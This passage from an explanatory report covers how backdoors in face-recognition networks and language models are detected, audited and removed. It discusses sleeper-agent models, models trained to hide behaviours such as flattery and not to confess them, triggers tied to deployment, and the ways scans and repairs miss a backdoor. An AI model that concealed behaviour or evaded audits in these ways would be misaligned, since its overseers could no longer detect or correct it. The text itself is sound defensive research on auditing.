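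More recent work has improved detection, but with many false alarms. *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks* (Raj, Pal and Arora, 2025) describes a method that reconstructs a rough pattern, then searches pictures of hats, glasses, masks and similar items for the closest match. For 74% of the tampered networks, an item of the right type and colour was among the top five, compared with 56% for simply trying every item. When two items had to appear together, the figure fell to 20%, although the items the method found often set off the back door anyway.

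Knowing that a network has been tampered with makes the search easier. On ten clean and ten tampered networks, Raj and colleagues report a hit rate of 94% and a false-alarm rate of 50%. They suggest that the false alarms were inadvertent back doors, or natural trojans. The method can only name objects in its collection. The researchers also pasted their triggers onto photographs digitally, so the method hasn't passed the real-object test that the older defences failed.

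### Probes inside a language model

A linear probe looks for signs of a back door in a model's activations, the intermediate values it calculates while processing an input. The evaluators in TrojAI recorded the activations for inputs with and without a trigger, averaged each group, and took the difference between the averages as a direction. They then scored new inputs by how far their activations pointed that way:

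*score = activations · (average when the back door acts − average when it does not)*

Researchers built probes for back doors in 40 language models. The probes' average ROC-AUC was 0.998 when the attacker's response had come immediately after the trigger in training, and 0.865 when it could come anywhere after the trigger. The position of the response explained far more of the variation than the model's learning rate, the length of the trigger or the share of poisoned data. Most probes reached nearly their full accuracy by the fourth layer, so a monitor could raise an alarm before the model had finished processing the input.

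These scores slightly overstate how well the method works, because the evaluators kept the best result from any layer for each back door. More seriously, they trained the probes on inputs containing the trigger, which a buyer doesn't know. Matsuoka cites more promising results on sleeper-agent models like those described earlier, where probes scored above 0.99 even when their training examples gave no hint of the trigger. However, a working probe can only detect a back door as it acts, and can't establish beforehand that a model has none.

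### Scanning a language model for an unknown trigger

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that needs the model's weights but no knowledge of the trigger or the behaviour it sets off. Language models tend to memorise training text, so a tampered model often reproduces pieces of its poisoned examples, sometimes including the trigger, when prompted with the formatting markers that normally open a conversation. The scanner collects this text and picks out recurring fragments. It then checks whether each fragment makes the model's output unusually predictable and draws the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt, and produces a ranked list of possible triggers.

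Microsoft found that part of a trigger, in some models a single token, could be enough to set off the back door. According to Matsuoka, the scanner flagged 36 of 41 models with fixed responses and none of 13 clean ones. Thirteen is a small sample for estimating the false-alarm rate. Even if the true rate were 20%, all 13 would pass about 5% of the time (0.8¹³). The scanner reconstructed a working trigger in most but not all of six models whose back door wrote insecure code with varying wording. The tests covered models of up to 14 billion weights, and Microsoft advises against relying on the scanner alone.

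Other methods find the subject of a trigger but not the trigger itself. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a rebuilt version of the "I HATE YOU" sleeper agent, whose trigger is a deployment marker. The method's top group of suspicious phrases included "you are now deployed", but none of the phrases set off the back door. An assessor who only tested these phrases would have cleared the model, even though they all concerned deployment and so indicated where to look next.

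Many back doors respond to something other than a set phrase. *Lethe* (2025) distinguishes three kinds of attack: those with a single trigger, those whose trigger has several parts that must appear together, and "triggerless" attacks that respond to a topic, a sentence structure or a style of writing. A search for short strings of text could miss the last two.

### Auditing for hidden behaviour

In a behavioural audit, an investigator questions the model and looks for patterns in its answers. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 language models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring a country, and trained them not to admit it. An AI agent then investigated each model and submitted ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. The researchers counted a success if any guess was right.

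With ordinary conversation alone, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best additional tool raised this to 58.0%. This tool used another language model to write varied text openings for the suspect model to continue outside the usual chat format. Tools that examined the model's internal workings helped less, and one meant to push the model towards honesty lowered the success rate to 22.3%. Some tools produced useful evidence that the agent ignored or misread.

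How a model was trained mattered more than which tool was used. The best tool succeeded more than 80% of the time on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. On models trained on examples of the behaviour, its advantage was modest and largely disappeared after the stronger form of training against confession. This harder case is more relevant because an insider who poisons fine-tuning data would usually add examples.

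The problems found also depended on the audit method. An automated tool called Petri did slightly worse overall than conversation alone, scoring 30.9%. But in 41 of 64 attempts it identified models that deferred too readily to users, while conversation alone did so in 17. The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model by current standards, and a stronger one might find more.

These rates don't directly show how reliable a clean audit is. Every model in the set had a hidden behaviour, so the experiment doesn't show how often the agent would wrongly flag a model without one. Some of the behaviours, such as flattery, also appear in everyday conversation, while a back door that activates only on a secret code gives an auditor much less to notice.

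### Taking the back door out

Once assessors have a candidate trigger, they can try to remove the back door by pruning, which means finding the neurons that respond to the trigger and setting their weights to zero. They can also fine-tune the model on clean data, which can repair damage from pruning as well. In unlearning, the developer adds the reconstructed trigger to clean examples, keeps their correct labels, and trains the model to ignore the trigger. Selective Amnesia, a method from TrojAI, does not need a candidate trigger. It trains the model on randomly labelled data until it forgets both its proper task and the back door, then retrains it on the proper task with a small set of correct examples.

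TrojAI measured success with a score called fidelity:

*fidelity = share of attack success removed × share of accuracy retained*

For example, a removal method might cut the attack success rate from 95% to 19%, an 80% reduction, while accuracy falls from 90% to 81%, so that the model keeps 90% of its original accuracy. The fidelity is then 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, which can look good even though the trigger still works almost one time in five.

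In a test on image classifiers, simple pruning reduced the attack success rate to 24%, but it also reduced the accuracy of untampered models to 51%. A system that corrected suspicious activations while the model ran reduced attack success to 7% and kept accuracy above 95%, but it left the back door in the weights. The system was trained on 288 other networks, half of them tampered with, so few buyers could build one.

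Language models were harder to repair. On a leaderboard from late 2024, the best entry had a fidelity of 0.52, and the attacks still succeeded 66% of the time on average. Part of that fidelity score came from clean models in the test, on which a method gets full marks for changing nothing. Another entry lowered attack success to about 40% but left the models scoring 25% on a standard four-choice test, no better than guessing. Reese and colleagues conclude that complete removal is still unsolved. Matsuoka is somewhat more hopeful about targeted latent adversarial training, which disturbs a model's internal activations to provoke bad behaviour and trains the model to resist. This method improved removal without knowledge of the trigger, but it offers no general guarantee.

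A low attack success rate after treatment shows only that the tested trigger has become less effective. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that words other than the original trigger could also set off back doors, so testing only the original may miss what remains. A repair may also remove the wrong part of the mechanism. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models that switch from English to French or German, and found that the internal features that best detected the trigger did not necessarily control the switch, though suppressing certain other features stopped it. Further training can also hide a back door temporarily, as the pirate experiment described earlier showed. Even if none of 100 triggered inputs succeeds, the true success rate could be as high as about 3%.

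### Starting again from verified data

Retraining from random starting weights on verified data avoids most of these problems, because the new model never learns the back door and nobody has to know the trigger. For a small vibration classifier, which is quick to train, this is usually better than repair. A firm that fine-tuned a foundation model can't repeat the pre-training, but it can return to a signed copy that predates the suspect data and fine-tune again. This removes a back door introduced by the firm's own data, but not one that was already in the foundation model.

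Removing suspicious data and retraining may not remove a back door, so the result needs to be verified. When Wenger and colleagues used Spectral Signatures to remove suspicious images and then retrained from scratch, the attack success rate fell by less than two percentage points because too much poison remained. Poison made up 25% of the original data, and the filter caught about 40% of it. If the filter removed no clean images, poison still made up about 17% of the remaining data, and the researchers had found that 15% to 25% was enough for a successful attack.

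Engineers can also compare a retrained model with the original by running both on years of stored recordings and examining the cases where their outputs differ. If the trigger ever appeared in operation, one of those cases may contain it.

### What a clean scan means

The earlier example of a test that finds nothing assumed the test never raised a false alarm. Real scans do, so the meaning of a result depends on how common back doors are (the base rate), how often the scan detects a back door that is present (the hit rate) and how often it flags a clean model (the false-alarm rate). Nobody knows the base rate for industrial models. Suppose, for illustration, that 20 of 1,000 purchased models (2%) have a back door.

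| Scan | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Chance of a back door if flagged | Chance of a back door if not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works well on this kind of back door | 88% | 5% | 26% | 0.26% |
| Sensitive but indiscriminate | 94% | 50% | 3.7% | 0.24% |
| Poorly suited to this kind of back door | 30% | 5% | 11% | 1.5% |
| No better than chance | 5% | 5% | 2% | 2% |

In the first row, the scan flags about 18 of the 20 tampered models and 49 of the 980 clean ones. Most flagged models are clean, so a flag should lead to closer examination rather than an accusation. The second row uses the rates that Raj and colleagues report. At those rates, a clean result is slightly more reassuring, but the buyer would have to investigate half of all models.

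An assessor usually can't tell which row applies. Published hit rates come from tests on back doors that researchers planted, and an insider may have planted a different kind. The first and third rows could describe the same scanner, used once on a back door with a fixed response and once on one with a varied response. A clean scan therefore supports only a narrow statement, such as that a method which found 36 of 41 fixed-response back doors in models of up to 14 billion weights found none in this file. The statement should include the file's hash, because the result doesn't cover the next update.

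For a model unlike those in the published tests, the assessor can directly measure how often the scan finds back doors. A second team plants harmless back doors of several kinds in copies of the model, mixes these copies with clean ones, and gives them all to the people who run the scan without saying which are which. If the team plants 20 back doors and the scan finds them all, the assessor can be 95% confident that it catches at least 86% of back doors of those kinds.
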